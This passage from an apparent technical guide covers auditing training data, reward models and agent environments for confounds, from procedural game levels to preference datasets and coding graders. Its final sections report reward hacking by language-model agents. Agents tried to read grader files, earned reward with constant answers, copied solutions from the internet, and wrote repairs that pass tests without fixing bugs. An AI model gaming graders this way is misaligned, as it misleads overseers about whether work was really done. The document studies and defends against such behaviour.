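The correlation of 0.5 understates how much an agent could rely on gap width. In every surviving level with a wide gap, the coin is on the right, so the agent can go right without looking for the coin. In levels with a narrow gap, the gap gives no information about where the coin is. A table of all four combinations of gap width and coin side shows both facts, which the coefficient obscures.

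The correlation also depends on what the generator redraws after rejecting a level. If it redraws only the gap, the coin stays on the left in half of the levels, and the gap in those levels is always narrow. This raises the correlation to about 0.58. If it redraws only the coin, the correlation is also about 0.58, but the coin is on the right in three quarters of the levels.

Removing the filter wouldn't help in this example, because the levels it excludes are unsolvable, and an agent that goes right at every wide gap loses no reward in training whether or not those levels are included. To separate the gap from the coin, a designer would have to change the game, for example by adding a bridge to some of the levels with a wide gap.

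A filter does more damage when it removes levels that the agent could have solved. This can happen if the solvability checker plays worse than the trained agent, or if the designers also reject levels for being too hard. *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark (2025)*, a set of 12 problems for comparing generators, warns that success on a problem only shows that a generator suits the hypothetical player its evaluation functions were designed for. An auditor can save the rejected levels and check whether a strong agent or an exact search can solve any of them. If so, the filter may have removed the distinguishing levels.

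In *Constructive generation methods for dungeons and levels*, Shaker, Liapis and colleagues call a method *constructive* if it runs in a fixed time and doesn't evaluate a level in order to generate it again. A constructive generator can still link properties of a level through its placement rules. For instance, if it places the obstacles first and then puts the coin in a random free spot, the coin's position depends on the obstacles.

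Bugs can have a similar effect to filters. In Procgen's Jumper, a rabbit looks for a carrot, but in about 7% of levels it starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot. These levels end after one step, nearly always without reward. A sample from the generator includes them, but the agent can't learn where to go from them. The developers have left such bugs in place so that researchers can reproduce published results.

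### When training changes the mix of levels

An auditor needs to examine the levels that the agent trains on, and these may differ from what the generator produces. If p(θ) is the probability that the generator produces level θ, and the training program gives that level a weight w_t(θ) at time t, then the agent trains on it with probability

q_t(θ) = w_t(θ) p(θ) / Σ_θ′ w_t(θ′) p(θ′).

A filter gives each level a weight of 0 or 1. A *curriculum*, which usually moves from easy levels to hard ones, changes the weights during training. An adaptive method sets the weights based on the agent's performance.

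#### Curricula

OpenAI sampled the difficulty of CoinRun levels uniformly throughout training. They noted that adjusting the difficulty to the agent's skill could make training more efficient, but kept uniform sampling for simplicity.

A curriculum can create an association that isn't present at any single stage. Suppose that in the first half of training 10% of levels have the coin on the right and 10% have a wide gap, and in the second half both figures are 90%. If the two properties are independent within each half, their correlation is 0 in each half but 0.64 in the combined data. Combining the stages can also hide an association. If the levels that distinguish the two goals all come in the second half, training appears to separate the goals in the combined data, although the agent spent the first half with no reason to prefer one over the other. An auditor should therefore tabulate each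 stage separately as well as the combined data.

Difficulty labels aren't a substitute for this audit. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that Procgen levels in easy mode can differ greatly in difficulty, and that some are harder than levels in hard mode. A curriculum that moves from one mode to the other may also change properties that have little to do with difficulty.

Tan and colleagues point out that levels with longer episodes contribute more training data, even without a curriculum. OpenAI estimated that a perfect CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. If half of the episodes took 50 steps and half took 500, the long ones would supply about 91% of the steps. An association that exists only in long levels would then appear in a much larger share of the training steps than of the levels. The auditor can report both shares.

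#### Adaptive selection

Adaptive methods can make the generator's output unrepresentative of the levels an agent trains on. Robust prioritized level replay, one of the methods Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, uses new levels only to estimate the agent's loss, and updates the agent only when it replays stored levels. An auditor who sampled fresh levels from the generator would therefore examine a distribution that the agent never trained on directly.

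The researchers recorded how often each method selected distinguishing levels for training. In most conditions, the methods selected these levels more often than the generator produced them, which helps explain why they often did better than standard training. They did not favor distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests when they used estimated instead of exact best returns.

With ACCEL, the agent may also train on edited levels that the generator never produced. An auditor of such a method needs a log of each level's seed, the edits made to it, and when the agent trained on it. The tables from step 4 should be built from this log. A selection rule can also reduce the share of distinguishing levels. For example, if the agent fails in those levels and the rule favors levels where the agent usually succeeds, the distinguishing levels become rarer as training continues.

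### Confounds in quantities

Some confounds come from the number of objects instead of their positions. In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted from Procgen's Heist, the agent picks up keys, uses one to open each chest it reaches, and earns a reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

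With K keys and C chests, the agent can open at most min(K, C) chests. When there are at least as many chests as keys, each key lets the agent earn one more reward, so collecting all the keys is a good strategy. Any keys beyond the number of chests are worthless. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent can open at most 3 chests in either, but 7 of the keys in a distinguishing level are useless.

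To find the confound, the auditor needs to subtract the number of keys from the number of chests in each training level and notice that the result is always positive. A table of object positions wouldn't reveal this, because the confound would exist even if every key and chest were placed at random, and separate counts of keys and chests wouldn't make it obvious. Differences and ratios between the quantities that affect the reward are generally worth tabulating, especially where one resource limits the reward available from another.

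In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of the keys. The extra keys couldn't increase its total reward, and collecting them first delayed the reward it could get. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Because the agent still opened chests, a test that recorded only whether it ever opened one would have missed the problem.

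The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent is holding. Occasionally, the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these displayed keys, leaving the remaining chests unopened.

The ratio of keys to chests may also have contributed to this. In training, an agent holding a key could usually find a chest to open, so the display would rarely have stayed full for long. The test levels had too few chests for all the keys, so some keys stayed on display. Langosco and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but an auditor could check it by recording how many keys trained agents hold at each step in both kinds of level.

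### What reading the code can miss

An auditor who checks the game's rules could easily overlook the key display. The rules distinguish held keys from keys in the maze, which are the only ones the agent can collect, but both appear on the screen as pictures of keys. The auditor should therefore look at the images the agent receives, at the same size and with the same cropping, and list everything that changes when the reward gets closer.

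Jumper's screen also includes a compass that shows the direction and distance of the carrot. The game calculates the compass reading from the carrot's position, so an agent could learn to reduce the displayed distance instead of looking for the carrot. No arrangement of carrots and obstacles can separate these two goals while the compass works properly. A tester would have to change the display, for example by making it point to an empty spot.

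Procgen has options that make images easier to inspect by replacing backgrounds with plain black, drawing objects as single-color rectangles, or showing the whole level instead of the area around the agent. These options are more useful for finding features than for testing trained agents, since an agent trained without them may fail simply because the images are unfamiliar.

Some training environments have no generator code to read. One example is a *learned simulator*, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention such models as one way to train agents in a wide range of situations. A learned simulator's associations come from its training data, so an auditor has no list of random draws to sort. The auditor can still generate episodes, label what appears in them and tabulate the labels. Creating distinguishing levels may be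 harder. For example, if the training data never showed a coin without a wall beside it, the simulator may add the wall even when a tester asks for a coin alone.

When a game's source is closed, the auditor can only record play and label what appears on the screen. The labeled recordings can reveal associations between visible objects, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. They can show that a property never changed during the recorded play, but not that it is fixed. Hidden rules about the reward or the end of the episode are even harder to find, because the auditor can notice them only if some policy happens to trigger them.

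### Tools for parts of the audit

No published tool appears to run the whole procedure automatically. C-Procgen, by Tan and colleagues, comes closest for these games. They observe that Procgen gives users little more than a level number and a difficulty mode, so users must change the source code to find out what a level contains. They rewrote the code to expose over 200 parameters across the 16 games, including rewards, map sizes and the agent's abilities.

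C-Procgen can report the parameter values it drew for each episode, which provides much of the data for the tables in step 4. A normal game step takes about 10% longer than in the original. Reading the parameters takes about a fifth as long as an original step and is usually done only once per episode. Testers can also set the parameters themselves, so they could create combinations that the original generator rarely or never produces. The software doesn't sort the parameters, calculate associations or identify possible proxies. Tan and colleagues mention tools for analyzing the parameters only as a possible future addition.

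The US Army Research Lab's extension is narrower. It can withhold a chosen share of the backgrounds, player pictures, enemy pictures or platform difficulties during training, then test agents on the full range. This shows whether an agent can cope with unfamiliar values of a property that already varies. The extension wouldn't reveal that CoinRun's coin is always at the end, because it can't withhold coin positions.

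*The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* automatically scores generators on whether their output meets set criteria. Mario levels, for example, must be playable, have 15 enemies that aren't floating, and use the same mix of tiles as the original game. A generator could meet all of these criteria and still put every reward in the same place.

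## Searching text and preference data for features that predict the label

An auditor of a text dataset has to search the examples for properties that correlate with the label, because there is no level generator to read. People or language models wrote the examples, usually without recording which properties they varied.

This matters especially for *preference data*, which developers use to train *reward models*. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a network R to give the preferred answer a higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

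P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts R to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The reward model then scores new answers, and those scores are the reward used to train an agent, often a language model.

If the preferred answer was also the longer one in nearly every pair, the reward model R can fit the data by scoring longer answers higher. The agent then earns reward for writing long answers. Unlike in CoinRun, where the reward was correct, a confound in preference data can make the reward wrong, so an agent that pursues it perfectly may still behave in a way nobody wanted.

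### Proposing patterns and screening them

Ravuru and Srivastava automated the search with a pipeline called UNMASK. They drew 5,000 examples, divided equally among the three labels, from MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier. They showed OpenAI's language model GPT-4o small batches of these examples without the labels and asked for surface patterns that recur but don't matter for the task. GPT-4o had to write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. One test checks whether the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first.

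GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, many of them repetitive or badly coded. The pipeline merged those with nearly identical descriptions. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether each pattern's test matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty tests. Finally, the pipeline merged patterns that both had similar descriptions and picked out many of the same examples, leaving 172.

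The next step measures how strongly each pattern goes along with each label. One pattern was the presence of any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "no" or "didn't", in the second sentence. (The odds ratio of 2.86 quoted earlier for "never" is the value for this whole list in the detailed results.) The published rates for the held-out examples correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Contradiction | Another label |
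|---|---|---|
| Negation word in the second sentence | 158 | 139 |
| No negation word | 342 | 861 |

With a negation word, the odds of contradiction are 158 to 139, or 1.14. Without one, they are 342 to 861, or 0.40. The *odds ratio* divides the first by the second:

(158 / 139) / (342 / 861) = 2.86

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. The odds ratio of 2.86 corresponds to a rise in the share of contradictions from 28% to 53%, so a contradiction is less than twice as likely, not 2.86 times as likely.

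*Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the pattern and the label were unrelated, given the row and column totals. It works even for tiny counts. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second. The published rates imply that it occurred in only about six held-out pairs, five of which were contradictions. Since a third of all pairs are contradictions, the chance of getting at least five out of six is about

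6 × (1/3)⁵ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁶ = 0.018.

A probability of 0.018 is unimpressive here, because 172 patterns and three labels make 516 tests, and about 26 of those would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. *False-discovery control* limits the expected share of such accidents among the results that pass. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

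p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m,

and keeps the first k results. For example, if 40 of the 516 results are to pass, the 40th smallest p-value must be no more than about 0.0039.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to 70% of the examples and also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. Patterns then had to pass again on the other 30%, which the "always" and "never" pattern did. After grouping patterns that tended to occur together, they kept the ten with the best scores. The score gave equal weight to the log odds ratio, the share of the label's examples that the pattern covered, and the share of matching examples that had the label.

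### Testing whether a model uses the patterns

The pipeline includes a quick test of whether a model relies on a pattern. It takes the examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often there than in examples without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so the test ruled none out. Examples with a pattern may also differ from the others in unrelated ways that mislead the model.

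The edits described earlier, which remove a pattern but keep the correct label, were more discriminating. GPT-4o wrote them, the pattern's own code confirmed the removal, and Qwen3-32B labeled the new pair without seeing what the label was supposed to be. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Here are five of the ten:

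| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | Yes | Yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | Yes | No |
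| "Always" type in the first sentence, "never" type in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The patterns with the highest odds ratios are rare and have the weakest evidence of use. The evidence doesn't settle whether the model relies on the pattern in the last row, though Ravuru and Srivastava interpret it as associated with the label but not relied on. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing negation words did (7.9). The test had only 27 distinct examples, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence for association without reliance is better for RoBERTa, whose average change stayed below 3 points in all three training runs for three patterns that BERT used.

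A yes-or-no result also doesn't show how heavily a model relies on a pattern. BERT and RoBERTa both tested positive for using shared words. HANS, a dataset built to make this shortcut fail, includes pairs in which the sentences share their words but the second doesn't follow from the first. It therefore works like a decorrelation test for text. On those pairs, BERT was right 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%.

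On film reviews, the pipeline found word lists with average odds ratios of about 5, such as "superb" and "excellent" for positive reviews. Thirteen lists had enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Edits that removed the listed words but kept the sentiment caused average shifts of under 1 point. This is reassuring, because a model that reads sentiment from the rest of the review should hardly change its answer. However, the result comes from one model and one training run.

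Having a language model write the patterns helped on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. A search for the ten single words most associated with toxicity found only insults. UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups that the dataset's creators had annotated, including Muslims and Black people, although UNMASK never saw those annotations. Removing the patterns that mentioned these groups lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 points. These figures are upper limits for the effect of any single pattern, because each edit removed every pattern present in the comment.

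One full run on MNLI cost less than $10 in language-model fees. The main limitation is that every pattern must be expressible as code that checks the text, so the search misses sarcasm, topic and writing style. An auditor could apply the same procedure to recordings of language-model agents, using success as the label.

### Length, format and refusals in a preference benchmark

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the discovery and screening steps on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences with six subsets. They had no reward model to test here, so the results show associations in the benchmark but not whether a reward model relies on them.

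| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Over 300 words | Rejection | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejection | 6.11 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a request for personal information | Preference | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preference | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preference | 22.7 |
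| Factuality | Section headers in Markdown, a simple formatting code | Preference | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejection | 2.00 |

Rejected answers tend to be longer in the Focus and Ties subsets, although people usually worry that reward models favor long answers. Preferring short answers would therefore inflate a reward model's score on these two subsets, and preferring long ones would lower it. The direction can differ between subsets, so an auditor who pooled them might see little association with length overall.

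The odds ratio of 161 is uncertain because it depends on a very small count. The share of matching held-out answers that were preferred rounds to 1.00, so the number of rejected answers with the pattern must be at or near zero, and one more would change the ratio greatly. Some associations are plainly accidents of the topic. In Ties, for example, answers that name a house from Harry Potter are more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 3.6. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 patterns passed, which could mean that the data has no surface signal or that the patterns couldn't express it.

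### How a weak correlation can take over a reward

Ranking confounds by strength and ignoring the weak ones is risky, as early experiments with simulated robots show. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated preferences from a known true reward, trained reward models on 52,326 pairs, and trained robots on the learned rewards.

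| Task | Accuracy on new preference pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failing robots above the successful ones, so the fault lay in the rewards and not in the robots' training.

In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used. The reward model also received *distractor features*, which were the angles and speeds of the joints. Speed had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the model gave it a slight positive weight. The robot then folded its arm and spun at speeds far beyond any in that data, so even a small weight produced a high score. When Tien and colleagues removed distractors from the input, success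 rose almost in proportion to the number removed.

Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the confound involved a feature that mattered to the task. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward for a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The signed difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. An auditor who listed only irrelevant features would have missed this, so the list should also include relevant quantities and the range of values they took.

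Accuracy on held-out preferences was a poor test for confounds, because the held-out pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs and have the same confounds. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robot behavior than others with 98.5%.

Later work named the problem *reward confusion*. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study it. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. In the other three, the goal has its usual position or color in 90% of training episodes and a wider range of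 positions or colors in testing.

Their method estimates which ranking would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, uses that estimate to choose which recordings to show a person, and inserts each new recording into a single ordered list. In a grid with a row of lava, its average return was 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0 over five training runs, compared with 8.7 and 12.8 for standard preference learning. The spread was large because some runs learned the false goal and others didn't. Confounded data can therefore produce a good or bad reward model depending on the random start, and an auditor who tests a single run may see only the good outcome. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for their method as not particularly strong, and every method did poorly in one of the six worlds.

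### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also search a reward model's internal activity. At each layer, the network represents a word or part of a word as a list of numbers h, in which a single number usually contributes to representing many different things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that translates h into a much longer list z, with most entries equal to zero, and then reconstructs h from it:

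z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common version is trained to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most entries at zero. Each entry of z, called an *SAE feature*, often responds to one recognizable thing, such as mathematical symbols.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that respond to formatting in reward models. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. For each SAE feature, they measured how much more active it was on the Markdown version and how consistent the difference was. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero as the reward model ran. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six models on the hard part of RM-Bench,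 a benchmark that tests whether reward models judge content over style.

Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun and colleagues conclude that models encode formatting early. But they searched only the first ten layers, because their sparse autoencoders came from the base language model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers badly, so formatting might also have effects in those later layers. Researchers must also suspect a particular confound before using the method, since the Markdown pairs can only reveal features that respond to Markdown.

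*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses SAE features to detect when a paraphrase or other meaning-preserving change has reversed a reward model's preference.

It is easy to misread what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature represents. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a language model's activity as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts at reasoning problems. The features that best distinguished the two groups separated them into clean clusters, with a *silhouette score* of 0.79. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the other. These features could easily have been labelled "good reasoning".

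The controls indicated that the features largely tracked whether the solution was complete. A simple classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies could also separate high-reward attempts from low-reward ones. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one, was 0.75 on held-out text, where guessing gives 0.5. Three structural cues alone reached 0.70: length, whether the reasoning section was properly closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward attempts and 69% of the low-reward ones.

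The score of 0.79 was partly due to selection, because Nagilla and colleagues chose features that separated the groups and then measured the separation on the same data. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no features that separated the groups well. Nagilla and colleagues establish that the clusters can't be taken as evidence of reasoning. It is less certain how much of the separation is due to completeness, because the structural cues' AUC varied by 0.20 between test splits and the word classifier did almost as well without digits and answer formatting.

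### Checking the audit

An audit can miss real confounds or report false ones, so it needs tests with known answers. An auditor could, for example, plant an artifact by adding "In summary," to 70% of the preferred answers and 30% of the rejected ones (an odds ratio of 5.4), and add a different phrase to half of each as a placebo. The search should report the first phrase and not the second. If it misses the first, its failure to find other features of that strength is weak evidence that none exist. To check the reliance test as well, the auditor can train one reward model on the altered data and one on the original, and see whether the test identifies the model that learned the phrase.

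Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, use a related check. They have language models score texts on many qualities, and mix in constructed measurements with known answers, such as the number of question marks. If the model gets those wrong, they rescore the batch. Ravuru and Srivastava detect patterns with code, partly because of a comparable test. On ten patterns with known answers, the best of three language models agreed with the code 94% of the time, but only 85% of the time on patterns that combined conditions. A person also reviewed 100 of their accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. They chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts each model uses, which gave them another set of known answers.

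A planted feature tests only for confounds of its own kind. To estimate how much a search has missed overall, Spangher and colleagues borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. If μ is the share of proposals in the last round that no earlier round had produced, and G is the improvement in prediction from that round, they estimate the value of everything still unfound as

G × μ / (1 − μ),

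plus an allowance for rare but important features. If 5% of the last round's proposals were new and they improved prediction by 2 points, the estimate is about 0.1 points before the allowance. The formula assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable features first. It also can't account for features that the search method is unable to express.

#### Matched pairs

An auditor can check how a feature affects a score by changing only that feature. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) took 353 programming problems and made four solutions to each: correct and buggy, each with and without added comments. They ran every solution to verify that the comments hadn't changed whether it passed the tests.

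A public reward model preferred the short correct solution to the commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time. When the correct solution had the comments instead, the model preferred it 61.5% of the time. Adding comments to buggy code raised its score by 0.154, almost as much as the 0.158 difference between correct and buggy code without comments.

Comments make code longer, so Weon and Kang tested whether length explained their effect on the reward model's score. They predicted the score from length and subtracted the prediction, but this increased the effect of adding descriptive comments to correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. The reward model gave higher scores to fuller descriptions but lower scores to a single bare comment line, so length was a poor proxy for the feature affecting the score. Subtracting a prediction based on several formatting features reduced all these effects to values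 statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, that correction did not work reliably on other comment styles, and it increased the effect of one.

#### Keeping twins in the same fold

Auditors often test a classifier by *cross-validation*. They divide the examples into parts called folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each fold has been used for testing. In a matched pair, a Markdown answer and its plain-text version share almost every word. If one is in the training folds and the other is in the test fold, the classifier can succeed by recognizing the content and score higher than it would on new prompts. Different answers to the same question can cause the same problem.

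Weon and Kang found such a leak in their own correction, which they tested on questions that each had several candidate answers. When they assigned answers to folds at random, the corrected score had a correlation of 0.047 with the surface features, just under their limit of 0.05. When they kept all the answers to a question in one fold, the correlation was 0.139, and they withdrew the claim that the correction had removed the association.

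Near-duplicates also inflate sample sizes. Ravuru and Srivastava had 55 accepted edits for the "always" and "never" pattern, but these came from only 27 original pairs, so they counted each original once.

### Whether length is part of what people want

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs. They may want thorough answers, which take more words, or they may be in a hurry and treat length as a sign of effort. Both explanations are consistent with the same odds ratio, and under either one the association between length and preference would replicate on held-out data. Editing the answers can show that a reward model uses length, but it can't show whether the model should use it.

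Weon and Kang also argue that no statistic computed from observed scores and labels can settle whether any surface feature is part of what the score is supposed to measure. They could treat comments as irrelevant in their programming experiment because they had defined quality as passing the tests. They don't claim that comments are worthless to people who read the code.

Treating a relevant feature as a confound can reduce a model's overall performance. Weon and Kang studied a model that finds the sentence that answers a question. They subtracted the part of its score predicted by surface features, such as the number of words shared with the question. On examples where those features pointed to the wrong answer, the AUC rose from 0.706 to 0.882. Over all examples, it fell from 0.932 to 0.836, because sentences that share words with a question often do answer it.

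UNMASK leaves this judgment to GPT-4o, which is instructed to propose patterns that aren't essential to the task. One of its patterns for toxic comments was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them had the largest effect of all ten patterns, about 67 points for BERT. But insults are much of what makes a comment toxic, so a model that responds to them may be performing the intended task. A similar question arises with refusals in RewardBench2, where declining to reveal someone's personal information is probably what the raters wanted, but the apology that comes with it may be incidental. An auditor could separate the two with answers that refuse without apologizing and answers that apologize and then comply.

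Spangher and colleagues use three checks to separate quality features from spurious ones. The first is whether a feature reflects something outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. The second is whether it correlates with other features, as first-person writing might with a popular genre. The third uses a language model to judge whether the feature is valuable, which again requires an opinion about what people ought to want.

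Developers can get better evidence by showing people two answers with the same content but different lengths. If people still choose the longer one, they like length for its own sake or find the longer version easier to follow. The developers must decide whether to train for that preference. Until they decide, they should keep length on the list of candidate features, since wrongly discarding a candidate can do more harm than testing it unnecessarily.

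## Auditing the environments that train language-model agents

Developers also train language models as agents that carry out tasks, such as repairing software or researching a question. A training environment has a task, a set of tools and an automatic *grader* that calculates the reward. In a typical coding environment, the task is a description of a bug, the tools let the agent edit files and run commands, and the grader runs tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. For work that tests can't check, such as a written report, another language model often scores the result against a list of criteria called a *rubric*.

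Auditors can rarely read all the environments and tasks used to train a language-model agent the way they could read the code of a small game. In *Avalon-M1*, for example, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model in 147 environments containing about 2.2 million tasks. Auditors therefore rely heavily on logs of what agents did and what reward they received.

### Two problems in the same logs

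Suppose an auditor has logs of 1,000 attempts to repair software and has checked independently whether each repair worked. The last column counts the attempts in which the agent edited only the file named in the bug report.

| Reward | Repair worked | Attempts | Edited only the named file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | No | 40 | 25 |
| 0 | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | No | 350 | 200 |

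In 40 attempts, the grader rewarded a repair that didn't work. Better tests would remove this unearned reward. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets such reward by exploiting the grader or the environment.

In all 600 successful repairs, the agent edited only the named file, so we can't tell from the reward whether it was looking for the cause of the bug or for something to fix in that file. Better tests wouldn't help, because all 600 rewards are correct. Comparing reward with real success identifies the 40 incorrect rewards, but finding the confound requires the last column, which is in the log only if somebody thought to record it.

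*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a deliberately simple case in which the right answer to every training question was option A. The labels were correct, but the trained model chose answers by their position.

Even task success can be hard to record. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends saving a record of every episode that keeps task success separate from any extra reward for behavior. The training software it describes gave the reward function only the agent's text and the correct answer, so the developers had to recover the other details from the transcript.

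### What developers report about their own audits

Zarov and colleagues, who work at the company General Reasoning, audited their logs every one to three days during training. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions and included four kinds of check:

- sessions that broke basic rules, for example by having more than one final result
- the share of sessions lost to technical errors
- suspicious commands and outputs, such as attempts to read the grader's files
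- clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, along with the three best sessions in each environment

When many sessions ended at the same score, it was usually because a constant answer earned much of the reward. In one programming environment, giving the same response to every test case earned 75% of the best honest solution's score. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly that score.

One of their remedies was to score the agent with *Youden's J*, which corrects for this kind of guessing:

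J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

If 93% of the cases are invalid, an agent that rejects everything is right 93% of the time, but its J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

Over the whole run, the developers made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories. The main flaws that let agents earn reward improperly were these:

| Flaw | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer or the hidden tests | 60 |
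| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agent could pass off an existing program as its own work | 15 |
| The agent could find a finished solution | 14 |
| The reward favored something other than success, such as using tools more often | 11 |
| The agent could store answers to known test cases | 2 |

These categories overlap, and they count environments with at least one fix, so they don't measure how many sessions earned improper reward. Zarov and colleagues first noticed many of the flaws in training sessions rather than in code review. When the developers closed one route, agents often switched to another. After the developers removed later repairs from the history of some software projects, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit got the solution from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

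Technical errors can also create misleading associations. If a crash produces a grade of zero, it has the same effect on training as a real failure. Zarov and colleagues point out that these zeros correlate with particular behavior. For example, if long test runs often crash the grader, the agent may learn to avoid thorough testing.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes more extensive screening before training. An agent attempted each coding task four times. A second agent worked out what a correct solution required, judged the four attempts, and compared its verdicts with the rewards. A rewarded failure suggested that the tests were incomplete, while an unrewarded success suggested that they were too strict or hadn't run properly. Another agent searched the environments for ways to get reward without doing the task. The developers fixed the flaws it found and reran it until it found no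 successful exploit in any environment.

Auditing of trajectories continued during training, and the grader set the reward for confirmed hacking to zero. The share of trajectories with confirmed hacking stayed below 2% throughout training for both versions of the model. Each training step used about 25,000 trajectories, so 2% would be about 500 per step. This share excludes any hacking the grader missed, which training could still reinforce.

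*IQuest-Q1* (2026) also describes cleaning environments beforehand, blocking suspicious actions and auditing trajectories, but gives no rate. In all three accounts, developers are reporting on their own systems. Each chose what to count and how to detect it, so Xiaomi's 2% can't be used to estimate the rate in other developers' environments.

### How often coding tests accept wrong solutions

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an existing set of real software bugs with known solutions. A language model tried to write repairs that would pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran the tests, then compared every passing repair with the known solution, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs.

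When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the repairs, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a repair that behaved differently from the known solution. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote them, the average over three runs was 57.8%, so the rate depends on the model writing the repairs as well as on the tests. Both models saw part of the known solution, which an agent in training wouldn't see. When Sonnet 5.5 wasn't shown that part, the rate fell to 32.0%.

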